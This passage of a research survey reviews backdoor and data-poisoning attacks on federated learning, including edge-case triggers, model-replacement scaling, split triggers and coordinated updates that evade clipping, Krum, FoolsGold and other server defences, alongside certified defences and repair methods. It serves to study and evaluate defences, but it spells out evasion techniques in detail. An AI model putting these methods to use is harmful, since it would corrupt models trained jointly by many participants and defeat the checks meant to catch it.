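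Xie and colleagues present their certified accuracies as curves, but their formula and default settings for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, give a rough estimate of the certified radius. One of 20 clients poisons 5 of every 100 examples, trains for 30 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and multiplies its update by ten in round 10. If 70% of the noisy copies vote for the leading label and 10% for the runner-up, the radius is about 1.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning two black pixels white is a change of 1.4, which already exceeds that radius. Even a unanimous vote of the 1,000 copies gives a radius of only about 2, because the server must allow for chance in the vote. The radius is also inversely proportional to the scaling factor, so it falls from 1.3 to 0.13 if the attacker multiplies by 100 instead of ten.

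The proof assumes that the training loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. This is not true of neural networks, so Xie and colleagues used logistic regression, a model with one layer, for all their experiments. The proof also assumes that all malicious clients attack only once, in the same round, by training on altered examples and scaling the result. Xie and colleagues expect that it can be extended to repeated attacks. The version of the formula in their experiments compares examples that have the same label, so it accounts for the trigger pattern in a poisoned image but not for the false label, which a backdoor also needs.

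According to the theorem, each clean round after the attack multiplies the square of the radius by a factor greater than 1, so with enough clean rounds the model could tolerate a backdoor of any size. But in the experiments, more rounds did not raise the largest certified radius. Xie and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, but ρ was always at least 200 times σ, and at that ratio the factor exceeds 1 by far less than a computer can normally represent. Clean rounds would help noticeably only if the server added so much noise that the model might no longer be accurate.

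### Voting among separately trained models

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*, raise a more basic objection to CRFL. Its proof requires changes to the training data to be small, but a malicious client can change its data as much as it likes. By their measure, CRFL's certified accuracy is zero with even one malicious client. FLCert's guarantee assumes a limit on the number of malicious clients and holds whatever those clients do.

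In the simpler version of FLCert, the server divides the clients into separate groups and trains one model per group, with FedAvg or any other rule. The models then vote on each input. Suppose 100 clients form 20 groups, and 15 of the 20 models recognise an image as a stop sign, four call it a speed limit sign and one calls it something else. Each client belongs to only one group, so a malicious client can at worst take over one model and change its vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead of 11 votes by two. If five malicious clients in five different groups do this, "stop" still wins by ten votes to nine, but a sixth could reverse the result. The prediction is therefore certified against five malicious clients. In general, the number of malicious clients a prediction is certified against is half the lead, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties.

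This argument holds for any kind of network, trigger or update. It also covers model replacement within a group, because Cao and colleagues assume that every group with a malicious client is compromised. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups and MNIST images spread evenly among the clients, they certified an accuracy of 81% against 100 malicious clients. The certified accuracy was about 74% when the clients' data were less alike.

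These numbers required groups of about two clients each. Using more groups protects against more malicious clients, but each model then learns from less data, so accuracy without an attack falls. When Cao and colleagues ran actual attacks with few malicious clients, a single global model generally did at least as well as FLCert, which was ahead only when there were more of them. Training takes no more work from clients than usual, because each client helps to train only one model and the small groups finish sooner. But the user has to store 500 models and run all of them for every prediction.

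Xie and colleagues mention the need for hundreds of models as a drawback of voting. A certificate against m malicious clients requires a lead of about 2m votes, so there must be at least that many groups. If 1% of a million phones were malicious, the server would need around 20,000 models. A consortium of 20 hospitals could form five groups of four, but even a unanimous vote would then protect it against only two malicious members, and each model would learn from only a fifth of the data. Because the certificate's limit applies to the number of malicious clients, one person who registers enough fake phones can exceed any limit.

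Voting also works less well when clients hold very different data. If a group has no client with images of sevens, its model cannot vote for "seven". *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by deliberately mixing the clients in each group. Every client first trains for one pass over its data and sends the update to the server. The server clusters the updates, on the assumption that clients with similar data send similar updates, and builds groups that each contain one client from every cluster.

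They tested the method with 100 clients of five types, each type holding only two of the ten digits. With 50 training images per client, accuracy without malicious clients was 90.2%, about the same as FLCert's 89.7%. Certified accuracy stayed above 80% for up to five malicious clients, compared with two for FLCert, and above 60% for up to nine, compared with three. Nine is close to the maximum for 20 groups, and certified accuracy above 60% at that level means that over 60% of the test digits received at least 19 of the 20 votes.

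Nakada and colleagues also ran a backdoor attack with model replacement. With eight malicious clients, CARVY-FL reduced the attack success rate by about 50% relative to FLCert on MNIST and by about 40% on Fashion-MNIST. With ten or eleven malicious clients, it sometimes did worse than FLCert. They put each malicious client in a different CARVY-FL group, so ten of them controlled half the votes, while FLCert's random grouping placed ten malicious clients in 8.7 groups on average.

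The weak point of CARVY-FL's certificate is the grouping step. FLCert assigns each client to a group by a hash of its user ID, which the client cannot change after registration, whereas CARVY-FL groups clients by the updates they send. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious client can influence which cluster the server places it in. A false update could also change the groups of many honest clients. Even without an attack, the clustering mistakenly produced 25 groups instead of 20 in two of the Fashion-MNIST trials. The proof that one client can change only one vote requires the groups to stay the same, so the certified figures hold only for clients that turn malicious after the server has formed the groups.

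## Backdoors aimed at rare inputs

Sun and colleagues tested clipping against a backdoor that honest training could correct, because honest clients could hold the same images of sevens with the right label. Wang and colleagues responded with the edge-case backdoor, which uses inputs that almost no honest client has. With such inputs, even plain data poisoning can get past clipping.

### Choosing the inputs

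Let P_X be the distribution of inputs. Wang and colleagues define a p-edge-case set as a set of labelled examples in which P_X(x) ≤ p for every input x, where p is small but greater than zero. The attacker can choose any labels, including wrong ones. The definition excludes inputs with zero probability because detectors find those more easily.

Any particular photograph has a minute probability, so in practice the attacker has to compare candidates with ordinary inputs. For this, the attacker

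1. runs ordinary examples through a trained classifier and records the activations in one of its last layers;
2. fits a Gaussian mixture to them, which is a sum of bell-shaped distributions, here one per class;
3. computes the density of each candidate input under this mixture and keeps the candidates with low density.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on a classifier for MNIST digits. Digits from ARDIS, a collection taken from Swedish church records of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, had much lower densities than MNIST's test digits. A conference reviewer of the paper objected that almost any foreign data, such as CIFAR photographs, would also have low density. The method finds unfamiliar inputs, but it does not show whether anyone will ever give them to the model. Wang and colleagues collected the rare inputs for their experiments by hand.

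Honest training seldom corrects an edge-case backdoor, because a client with no pictures of a certain aircraft does not directly train the model to label it correctly. However, CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 training images of other aircraft, and learning from those may also help the model label the rare one correctly again. Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor either, because the test data contain few or no such inputs.

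### Tasks and targets

Wang and colleagues built five backdoors. The second column gives the total number of clients and the number the server sampled each round.

| Dataset | Clients | Rare inputs | Attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 (10) | Aircraft in Southwest Airlines livery | Truck |
| EMNIST digits | 3,383 (30) | Sevens from ARDIS | One |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 (10) | People in traditional Cretan costume | A random class |
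| Sentiment140 tweets | 1,948 (10) | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative |
| Reddit posts | 80,000 (100) | Unfinished sentences about Athens | An unflattering last word, such as "rude" |

The sets of rare inputs were small. The aircraft set had 245 photographs, 196 for training and 49 for testing. Rotating each photograph by 90, 180 and 270 degrees increased these numbers to 784 and 196. The digit attacker mixed 66 ARDIS sevens with 100 ordinary EMNIST images. In the Reddit task, Wang and colleagues tested the model on the same sentences that the attacker had trained on, so the result does not show whether the backdoor works in new contexts.

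The strength of the attack depends on the mix of rare and ordinary examples in the malicious client's data. With too few rare examples, the backdoor was weak, and Wang and colleagues give this as the reason data poisoning failed in earlier studies. Using only rare aircraft also weakened it. The attacks worked well when rare inputs made up more than half of the client's data.

### Three kinds of attacker

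The weakest attacker can only poison data. A stronger one also uses projected gradient descent, as Sun and colleagues did, to keep its model within a distance δ of the global model. In the aircraft experiment, the server clipped updates to a maximum length of 2, and the attacker also set δ to 2. Projecting the model back once every ten training steps worked better than doing so at every step.

The third attacker combines projection with model replacement. The server weights clients by dataset size, so the attacker multiplies its update by n_S/n_i, where n_i is the number of examples it holds and n_S is the total held by all sampled clients. The attacker must therefore estimate n_S, and it must also use a smaller δ to leave room for the scaling. For the aircraft, δ was 0.1 under clipping, which allows scaling by a factor of 20.

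### Results against five defences

In the main tests, one malicious client took part in every tenth round, so one update in 100 was malicious for CIFAR-10 and one in 300 for EMNIST. Training began from models that already worked fairly well, such as a CIFAR-10 classifier with 77.7% accuracy.

Both attackers that used projection got past all the defences compared: clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA. Krum keeps the one update closest to its neighbours, Multi-Krum keeps several, and RFA replaces the average with a geometric median, which is less sensitive to outliers. Krum could even help the attacker, because it discards the honest updates whenever it selects the malicious one.

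These successes required tuning. An aircraft attacker with δ = 2 failed against Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA, so Wang and colleagues lowered the starting distance to 0.5 or 1.5 and shrank it by 0.2% per round. They could repeat the experiment until the settings worked, but a real attacker would have to guess the server's rule and tune against a private simulation.

Data poisoning alone worked against clipping and RFA, which slowed the backdoor without stopping it. It failed against Krum and Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 because training on the poisoned mixture produced an unusually large update. On the tweets, it worked against Multi-Krum but not Krum.

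The fifth defence, weak noise added to the global model, could stop the data-poisoning attack on CIFAR-10, but it also lowered main-task accuracy. At higher noise levels, accuracy fell more on correctly labelled Southwest aircraft than on ordinary images. Rules that reject unusual updates can also exclude honest clients with rare data. When Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled Southwest aircraft, Krum never selected any of their updates.

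Wang and colleagues varied the attack from one malicious update per round to one every 100 rounds, and also sampled clients at random with 0.5% to 5% of them malicious. With fewer malicious updates, the backdoor developed more slowly, but the attack could still work if training lasted long enough. Networks with more parameters learned the backdoor more easily, but smaller networks were less accurate on the main task.

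### Honest clients with correct labels

To test how much the attack depends on rarity, Wang and colleagues gave part of each rare set, correctly labelled, to honest clients. In one version, the attacker kept half of the rare inputs and about 2% of honest clients held the rest. In another, the attacker kept a tenth and about 5% of honest clients held the rest. ASR fell in all five tasks as honest clients received more of the rare inputs, but the attack remained fairly strong when they held half.

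A reviewer found this surprising because half of the labels were now correct. The sampling schedule may explain it. In the CIFAR-10 task, 2% of clients is four clients, and each takes part in one round out of 20. Over ten rounds, the server therefore samples about two of them, who together hold a quarter of the rare images if the four split their half equally. The attacker takes part once in those ten rounds, with the other half, so the wrong labels enter training twice as often as the correct ones. When the four clients hold nine tenths of the rare images, the correct labels enter 4.5 times as often as the wrong ones.

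An attacker who wants the backdoor to persist therefore needs inputs that are rare among the participating clients. For example, an airline livery that is missing from CIFAR-10 may be common in the phone photos of people who live near airports the airline serves.

### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a network open to adversarial examples is open to backdoors. Suppose that a small change to each rare input, of length at most ε, makes the network give the attacker's label. The attacker wants the unchanged rare input to get that label too, and can achieve this by altering the weights of a single layer:

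1. For every ordinary input, the altered layer must produce the same output as before. The later layers have not changed, so the network's answer stays the same.
2. For every rare input, the altered layer must produce the output that the original layer gives for the adversarial version of that input. The later layers then lead to the attacker's label.
3. These requirements form a system of linear equations in the layer's weights. If the inputs' activation vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the system has a solution.

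The smallest solution changes the weights by at most

ε · √k / ρ

where k is the number of rare inputs and ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of activations. This value approaches zero as the activation vectors come close to being linearly dependent. With ε = 0.1, k = 100 and ρ = 0.5, for example, the bound is 2. A network that small changes to its inputs can fool may therefore need only a small change to its weights. The proof also gives a lower limit, which is high when a rare input's activations lie close to those of an ordinary input. This is a further reason to choose unusual inputs.

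The condition in step 3 is hard to meet because the layer must receive at least as many activations as there are ordinary and rare inputs combined. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but the fully connected layers in Wang and colleagues' network for it received only 512 activations. One reviewer of their paper also noted that real activations tend to be strongly correlated, which would make ρ tiny and the bound useless.

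The theorem covers fully connected networks and guarantees the wrong label only on the listed rare inputs, not on new pictures of the same aircraft. It proves that suitable weights exist, but experiments are needed to show whether one client among many can move the global model to them.

### How hard is detection?

In a second result, Wang and colleagues consider a defender who has a finished network f and a function g that gives the correct answer for every input. They prove that deciding whether f and g differ on any input is NP-hard, so no method solves every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider false.

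The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether some choice of true or false values for a formula's variables satisfies every clause. Each clause lists three conditions on the variables and is satisfied if at least one holds. Wang and colleagues turn the formula into a network that takes 1 for true and 0 for false. The network counts the satisfied clauses, subtracts one less than the total number of clauses, and replaces a negative result with zero. It therefore outputs 1 if every clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise.

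Fractional inputs do not help, because rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. If g is zero everywhere, f differs from g exactly when the formula has a solution. A method that could always find such a difference could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem.

The proof rules out an efficient test that is exact for all networks and all inputs, but a practical detector can be useful even if it misses some backdoors and searches only inputs that could plausibly occur. Software often solves large 3-SAT problems that arise in practice, even though the worst cases are hard. In the proof, every ordinary mistake also counts as a difference between f and g. The proof does not cover defences that examine updates during training or keep a backdoor from forming.

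Wang and colleagues' third result concerns searches that follow gradients. They construct two networks that give the same outputs and have zero gradients everywhere outside a small region, so a search starting outside it has no gradient to follow. In the printed proof, however, the region contains every input whose average value is at least 1/2, which is about half of all inputs under the uniform distribution they assume. Raising the threshold to 3/4 repairs the argument. A random input then falls in the region with probability at most e^(−n/8), where n is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is below 10^(−166). But real images are far from uniformly distributed, and a defender can start the search from realistic ones.

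### Later tests

Dao and colleagues also ran the edge-case attack in BackFed's 300-round test. The table compares it with a fixed patch under plain averaging.

| Attack | Dataset | ASR at the end of the attack | Highest ASR | Lifespan in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-case | CIFAR-10 | 46.6% | 50.5% | 0 |
| Fixed patch | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 |
| Edge-case | FEMNIST | 91.6% | 94.0% | 198 |
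| Fixed patch | FEMNIST | 65.2% | 67.9% | 48 |

Dao and colleagues conclude that the edge-case attack depends on the dataset but generally lasts longer than a fixed patch. Their results support this for FEMNIST but contradict it for CIFAR-10. The attack had barely reached the 50% threshold on CIFAR-10, so its lifespan of 0 there does not mean that the backdoor vanished at once.

The CIFAR-10 result is weaker than the original paper would suggest, even though BackFed's attacker controlled a larger share of clients. This is possibly because BackFed's malicious clients poisoned only 31% of their examples, while Wang and colleagues recommend more than half. BackFed's low server learning rate may also have slowed the attack. On FEMNIST, the backdoor may be easier to learn if it again turns sevens into ones, since the digits look alike.

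The defences in BackFed gave similarly mixed results. With clipping, the attack success rate (ASR) on FEMNIST was 93.8%, slightly higher than without it. With RFA, ASR was 54.0% on CIFAR-10 and 96.5% on FEMNIST. Krum lowered ASR to 32.5% on CIFAR-10 but did not lower it on FEMNIST, where it was also 96.5%.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested six backdoor attacks, including this one, with randomly sampled clients, at most 10% of them malicious, and no scaling. They also varied the clients' computing power and network connections. Across these attacks, success became less stable and depended more on the dataset. The rare-input attack remains a common test for new defences. For example, *TASER* (2026) uses it on EMNIST and CIFAR-10 to evaluate a defence for training without a central server.

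### Natural-looking triggers

An attacker can also use a natural feature that is not rare. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) presents SABLE, an attack whose triggers are ordinary objects. In one task, sunglasses cause a model that classifies hair as black, blond, brown or grey to predict "black". In the other, a small blue cap above a stop sign causes the model to classify the sign as another priority sign.

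The attacker makes the trigger images with an image-editing model that follows written instructions, such as "add black sunglasses to this person". It discards edits with visible flaws and keeps pairs of pictures that differ only in the trigger. The malicious client then trains with three aims:

- give the correct label to the clean picture and the attacker's label to the edited one;
- keep the network's internal representations of the two pictures at least a set distance apart, so that it learns to respond to the sunglasses and not to the face or background;
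- keep the parameters close to the global model.

The client also limits changes to parameters that matter most for ordinary images. Herath and colleagues compared SABLE with a simpler method that trains on a mixture of clean and edited pictures, without scaling. The table gives ASR for both methods, using ResNet-18 for hair and VGG-16 for signs. Trimmed mean drops the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging, while FLAME and FilterFL try to filter out backdoored updates.

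| Server's rule | Hair, simple | Hair, SABLE | Signs, simple | Signs, SABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 77.2% | 81.3% | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0% | 86.5% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1% | 84.5% | 63.4% | 98.4% |
| FLAME | 59.3% | 59.8% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| FilterFL | 62.1% | 87.8% | 89.8% | 90.0% |

SABLE's clearest advantage was against Multi-Krum, but there it also reduced main-task accuracy. On hair colour, accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 89.9% under the simple attack and 87.5% with only honest clients.

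Herath and colleagues conclude that tests with corner patches can make defences look too strong. Their experiments do not test this directly, because none used a corner patch under the same conditions. Both columns for each task use the natural trigger, so SABLE's gains come from its training method. The researchers acknowledge that natural triggers alone do not reliably get past the defences.

The attacker was also much stronger than in the edge-case experiments. Two of only eight clients were malicious, and all eight took part in every round. In a separate test with ten clients, ASR rose with the share of malicious clients and reached 100% when four of the ten were malicious. The triggers were digital edits, so it is not yet known whether real sunglasses in front of a camera, or a real cap on a street sign, would work as well.

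## Triggers split across several clients

An attacker who controls several clients can give them all the same trigger or split it among them. In a distributed backdoor attack (DBA), each client trains on a different piece of the trigger, and the attacker assembles the pieces only when using the backdoor. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the attack and reported that it was stronger, more persistent and harder to detect than a backdoor from one client with the whole trigger. More recent experiments suggest that most of this advantage came from using more clients, not from splitting the trigger.

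### How DBA works

The trigger for images consists of four white bars, in two rows of two, in the top left corner. On CIFAR-10, each bar is six pixels wide and one pixel high, with gaps of three pixels between bars. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker assigns one bar to each of four malicious clients.
2. Each client adds its bar to some of its training images and changes their labels to the attacker's target, such as "bird". On CIFAR-10, it does this to 5 of the 64 images in each batch.
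3. Each client trains on the mixture of poisoned and ordinary images and sends its update, which it may scale up as in model replacement.
4. The server averages the updates, so the global model learns from all four bars.
5. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds all four bars to an image.

No training image ever contains the full trigger.

Xie and colleagues tested DBA on CIFAR-10, MNIST, Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and 1.8 million loan records from Lending Club. The image experiments had 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. In the loan experiment, each of 51 clients held the records of one US state. Three malicious clients each set two features of a loan record, such as the number of bankruptcies, to values slightly above the highest in the data.

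The experiments used two attack schedules. In the multi-shot attack, all the malicious clients took part in every round without scaling their updates, and honest clients filled the remaining places. In the single-shot attack, each malicious client took part once and multiplied its update by 100, or by 30 on the loan dataset. On MNIST, the four malicious clients attacked one at a time, in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18. When all of them submitted scaled updates in the same round, the global model changed too much and lost its accuracy on the main task.

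### The claims for DBA

Xie and colleagues compared DBA with a single client that trained on the full trigger. In the multi-shot test, DBA had the higher ASR on all four datasets. In the single-shot test on MNIST, DBA still had an ASR of 89% after 50 rounds, compared with 21% for the single client. The full trigger also worked better than any one bar. A poisoned model classified a handwritten 4 correctly when the image carried one bar, but classified it as a 2 when the image carried all four.

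"DBA: Distributed Backdoor Attacks against Federated Learning" tested the attack's stealth against RFA, which combines client updates using their geometric median, and FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients that repeatedly send similar updates. Against FoolsGold on MNIST, DBA reached an attack success rate of 91.6% by round 30, while the single-client attack reached 2.9%.

These comparisons gave DBA more resources than the single-client attack. Xie and colleagues kept the total number of trigger pixels about equal, but DBA used more attackers. On CIFAR-10, each of the four DBA clients added 6 pixels to 5 images per batch, while the single client added 24 pixels to 5 images, so both attacks added 120 pixels in total. Together, the DBA clients poisoned 20 images instead of 5 and sent four updates instead of one. In the multi-shot test, they supplied 40% of the updates in every round,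 compared with 10% for the single client.

The same imbalance may explain the FoolsGold result. On MNIST, FoolsGold gave almost full weight to each DBA client and to the single client. The DBA clients had a combined weight of 3.98, compared with 1.00 for the single client, so they had about four times the influence.

An appendix to the DBA paper compares the two attacks more evenly. The single client attacked as many times as the DBA clients did together, but used fewer poisoned samples each time. When the single client poisoned a smaller share of each batch, DBA did better on MNIST and the loan data, but the single client did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Xie and colleagues did not consider this test entirely fair, because the single client could attack several times and each DBA client only once. When the single client instead trained on a smaller dataset, DBA lasted longer on all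 three image datasets.

### Variants

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, tried to make the backdoor last longer. Their attack, FCBA, takes all 14 (2⁴ − 2) combinations of one, two or three of the four bars and gives each to a different malicious client. For single-shot attacks, they measured ASR after 120 clean rounds on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs.

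| Dataset | DBA | FCBA |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.7% | 79.5% |
| GTSRB | 1.0% | 57.8% |

FCBA and DBA used the same number of trigger pixels, but FCBA submitted 14 scaled updates and DBA only 4. Liu and colleagues tested whether this difference mattered by spreading DBA's poisoned pixels over 14 rounds, with either 4 or 14 clients. They concluded that both the additional rounds and the overlapping combinations made the backdoor last longer, but that the effect of additional clients was unclear.

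The review *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes other variants, including SSRDBA, which gives clients overlapping shares of the trigger. Without overlap, a piece may never reach the global model if the server does not sample the client that holds it, or if that client does not cooperate. With four pieces and four clients, client 1 might hold pieces 1 and 2, client 2 pieces 2 and 3, client 3 pieces 3 and 4, and client 4 pieces 4 and 1. Any three of the clients then cover the whole trigger.

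Another problem is detection. In SADBA, the malicious clients adapt their trigger patterns and training instead of using fixed trigger pieces. The training objective accounts for two backdoor detectors, but the published experiments do not test the attack broadly against defences.

Other attacks keep one complete trigger and coordinate the updates. In CoBA, the malicious clients optimise a shared trigger together with their local models, and limit how far those models drift. An attack designed for networks of small connected devices shortens each update while keeping their sum the same. For example, the updates (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5 and add up to (6, 0). If both clients send (3, 0) instead, the sum is the same, but each update has length 3. A server that inspects updates one by one is then less likely to flag them. This kind of coordination requires the malicious clients to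 communicate during training and take part in the same rounds.

### Separating the split from the number of attackers

Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 attack studies, none of which compared a split trigger with a full trigger delivered by the same attackers. They also examined 15 papers that use DBA to test a defence or to provide a baseline for another attack. Four of these papers did not report how many clients ran DBA, and none measured whether a single piece of the trigger still worked.

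Lian and colleagues therefore ran the missing comparison. Their main experiments had 100 clients with non-IID data, ten of which took part in each round, and four versions of the attack:

- one malicious client with the full trigger;
- four malicious clients, each with the full trigger;
- four malicious clients with one bar each, as in DBA;
- four malicious clients with two bars each, as in SSRDBA.

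All versions used the same data and the same sequence of sampled clients. The four-client attacks also matched in their numbers of malicious updates and poisoned images. The difference between the first two versions therefore shows the effect of adding attackers, and the difference between the second and third shows the effect of splitting the trigger.

In the main setting, the server sampled clients at random for 200 rounds, followed by 100 clean rounds. The malicious clients did not scale their updates. Lian and colleagues planned 510 of the study's 875 runs in advance and completed 490 of those. They added the other 365 after seeing the main results and describe them as exploratory. All the experiments trained image classifiers with FedAvg and used patches of pixels as triggers, so they do not show how splitting affects triggers in text, for example.

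The table gives the ASR without a defence, averaged over five random seeds. Each cell shows the ASR at the end of the attack, followed by the ASR after 100 clean rounds.

| Dataset and network | One client, full trigger | Four clients, full trigger | Four clients, one bar each | Four clients, two bars each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5% / 17.2% | 87.0% / 53.2% | 86.4% / 43.6% | 88.4% / 56.6% |
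| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3% / 23.7% | 81.1% / 60.8% | 75.4% / 44.3% | 82.4% / 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 63.9% / 62.3% | 97.8% / 96.1% | 99.4% / 98.2% | 99.9% / 99.7% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 41.5% / 18.4% | 92.0% / 67.3% | 36.0% / 29.0% | 78.8% / 64.2% |

Adding attackers raised the attack success rate with every seed in all 30 comparisons. The average gain ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The largest gain came from a test with 14 attackers, while the largest gain with four attackers was 64.6 points.

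Splitting the trigger had a smaller and less consistent effect. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the split trigger was almost as effective as the full one at the end of the attack, but its effect faded faster. Giving clients overlapping shares of two bars each corrected this. After 100 clean rounds, these clients did about as well as clients with the full trigger, while using half as many trigger pixels.

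The split trigger did very badly on the small convolutional network for MNIST largely because the malicious clients trained too little. Lian and colleagues had chosen the number of training passes so that the attack with the full trigger worked well, which took only two passes on MNIST. When each malicious client had only one bar of the trigger, the backdoor often failed to form at all in two passes. When both attacks used six passes, the split trigger did slightly better than the full one. In all the comparisons where both attacks had the same opportunity for tuning, splitting changed ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points.

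Lian and colleagues also repeated DBA's single-shot schedule on CIFAR-10. After 100 clean rounds, four clients with one bar each had an ASR 8.5 points higher than one client that attacked once, which agrees with the original claim. But four clients that each used the full trigger had an ASR 22.8 points higher than that single client. One client that attacked four times with the full trigger came within 6.1 points of the four full-trigger clients and, on average, did better than the four with one bar each. The number of malicious updates therefore mattered more than the number of pieces the trigger was split into.

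FCBA's overlapping combinations had a similarly modest effect. On CIFAR-10, 14 clients with different combinations were 1.0 point ahead of 14 clients with the full trigger at the end of the attack, and 9.1 points ahead after 100 clean rounds. By comparison, increasing the number of clients with the full trigger from one to 14 added 48.7 points at the end of the attack and 58.2 points after the clean rounds.

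### DBA under random sampling

In BackFed, Dao and colleagues used the same share of malicious clients for DBA and the fixed patch, and sampled all clients at random. Together, the pieces of the DBA trigger had as many pixels as the fixed patch, so each poisoned image contained fewer trigger pixels under DBA.

| Dataset | Attack | ASR at the end of the attack | Highest ASR | Lifespan in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
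| CIFAR-10 | DBA | 37.8% | 46.1% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed patch | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 |
| FEMNIST | DBA | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0 |
| FEMNIST | Fixed patch | 65.2% | 67.9% | 48 |

Dao and colleagues argue that DBA depends on the malicious clients taking part in the same round. In the original multi-shot test, the server received updates for all four bars of the trigger in every round, so it could combine them. With random sampling, updates for different bars arrive in different rounds, and honest training can weaken one before the next arrives. If four of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples ten at random, all four take part together only about once in 18,700 rounds. They report that DBA became stronger and lasted longer when they made the malicious clients participate together.

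Forcing the malicious clients to participate also lets the attacker send many more updates. Four malicious clients send four updates per round if they always participate, but an average of 0.4 if the server samples clients at random. Comparing forced and random participation over the same number of rounds therefore does not show whether the trigger pieces need to arrive in the same round.

Lian and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using a 20-round attack with forced participation and a 200-round attack with random sampling, which have the same expected number of malicious updates. After 100 clean rounds on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the split trigger was 6.0 points behind the full trigger in the forced-participation attack and 9.6 points behind in the random-sampling attack. The split trigger thus seems to do somewhat better when the malicious clients take part together, but not by enough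 to explain BackFed's results. Insufficient local training may be another reason, especially on FEMNIST, where BackFed also uses a small convolutional network and the DBA backdoor did not form at all.

### What a model learns from the pieces

Experiments by Lian and colleagues show that a distributed backdoor can activate without every piece of its trigger. They tested every combination of the trigger's four bars on 60 models that had learned from clients with one bar each, and none of the models needed all four. The most effective single bar had a median ASR equal to 86% of the full trigger's. In 19 of the models, one bar alone reached an ASR of at least 80%. These results contradict Dao and colleagues, who write that a distributed backdoor activates only when all the necessary pieces are present.

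After training on the full trigger, by contrast, the best single bar reached a median of only 19% of the full trigger's ASR. This difference makes sense because each DBA client trains the model to associate its own bar with the target label. The model therefore learns several triggers, which usually work better together. A defence that stops only the full pattern could leave a usable backdoor.

### The position of the pieces

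DBA places the four bars of its trigger close together. When Lian and colleagues moved them apart, splitting the trigger became an advantage. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, after 100 clean rounds, the split trigger's attack success rate (ASR) was 9.6 points lower than the full trigger's in the compact layout, 3.8 points higher with the bars eight pixels apart, and 16.6 points higher with the bars in the four corners of the image. Moving the bars from the compact layout to the corners raised the split trigger's ASR by 28.5 points and the full trigger's by only 2.3.

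In the corner layout, the split trigger also beat the full one with every seed on CIFAR-10 with VGG-11, on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB. After 100 clean rounds, its average lead was 10.0, 18.5 and 2.6 points respectively. With only five seeds, however, even a win with every seed gives a p-value of 0.0625 in a two-sided sign test, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The corner experiments were also among the runs added later. They changed both the distance between the bars and their position in the image, so it is not clear which of the two helped.

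Xie and colleagues had found the opposite in their tests, where DBA had a low ASR when the bars were in the corners. They suggested that a convolutional network, which processes small neighbourhoods of pixels, could not recognise widely spaced bars as one trigger. But if each bar works as a trigger on its own, the network does not need to recognise them together.

Differences between the experiments may explain the conflict. Xie and colleagues used single-shot attacks with scaled updates, while Lian and colleagues tested the corners only with repeated, unscaled updates. In Lian and colleagues' experiments, the corner split also failed on the small convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, by about 63 points at the end of the attack. The clients trained those networks for only two passes, and nobody repeated the test with more.

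### Defences and repair

Lian and colleagues' tests do not support the claim that splitting a trigger helps it evade defences. The table below gives ASR on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at the end of an attack by four randomly sampled clients, using the compact layout. FLTrust, one of the defences, compares each update with one that the server computes from its own clean data.

| Defence | Full trigger | One bar each |
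|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 86.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% |
| Clipping with noise | 71.5% | 60.7% |

Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust accepted a smaller share of the malicious updates when the trigger was split. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they kept the attack success rate below 3% for both split and unsplit triggers. Lian and colleagues did not test these defences against the corner layout, which worked better for the split trigger.

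They also did not test RFA or FoolsGold, the two rules that Xie and colleagues had reported DBA could evade. BackFed tested both rules, with equal shares of malicious clients for the two attacks. On CIFAR-10, the ASR against RFA was 61.6% for DBA and 81.0% for the fixed patch. Against FoolsGold, it was 22.6% for DBA and 86.5% for the patch. DBA therefore probably seemed stealthier in the original tests because it used more attackers.

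A server can also try to repair a model after training. Lian and colleagues tested this with 100 clean images, which not every server would have. Fine-tuning on those images, with or without first removing parts of the network, left the backdoors in place. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and retrains the model to ignore it, worked better. With the compact layout on ResNet-18, it lowered the ASR of the full trigger from 87.0% to 20.9% and that of the split trigger from 86.4% to 11.7%.

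The repair also weakened the individual bars. In every model where Neural Cleanse pushed the full trigger's ASR below 20%, each bar alone had an ASR below 50%, so these repairs did not miss a working piece of the trigger.

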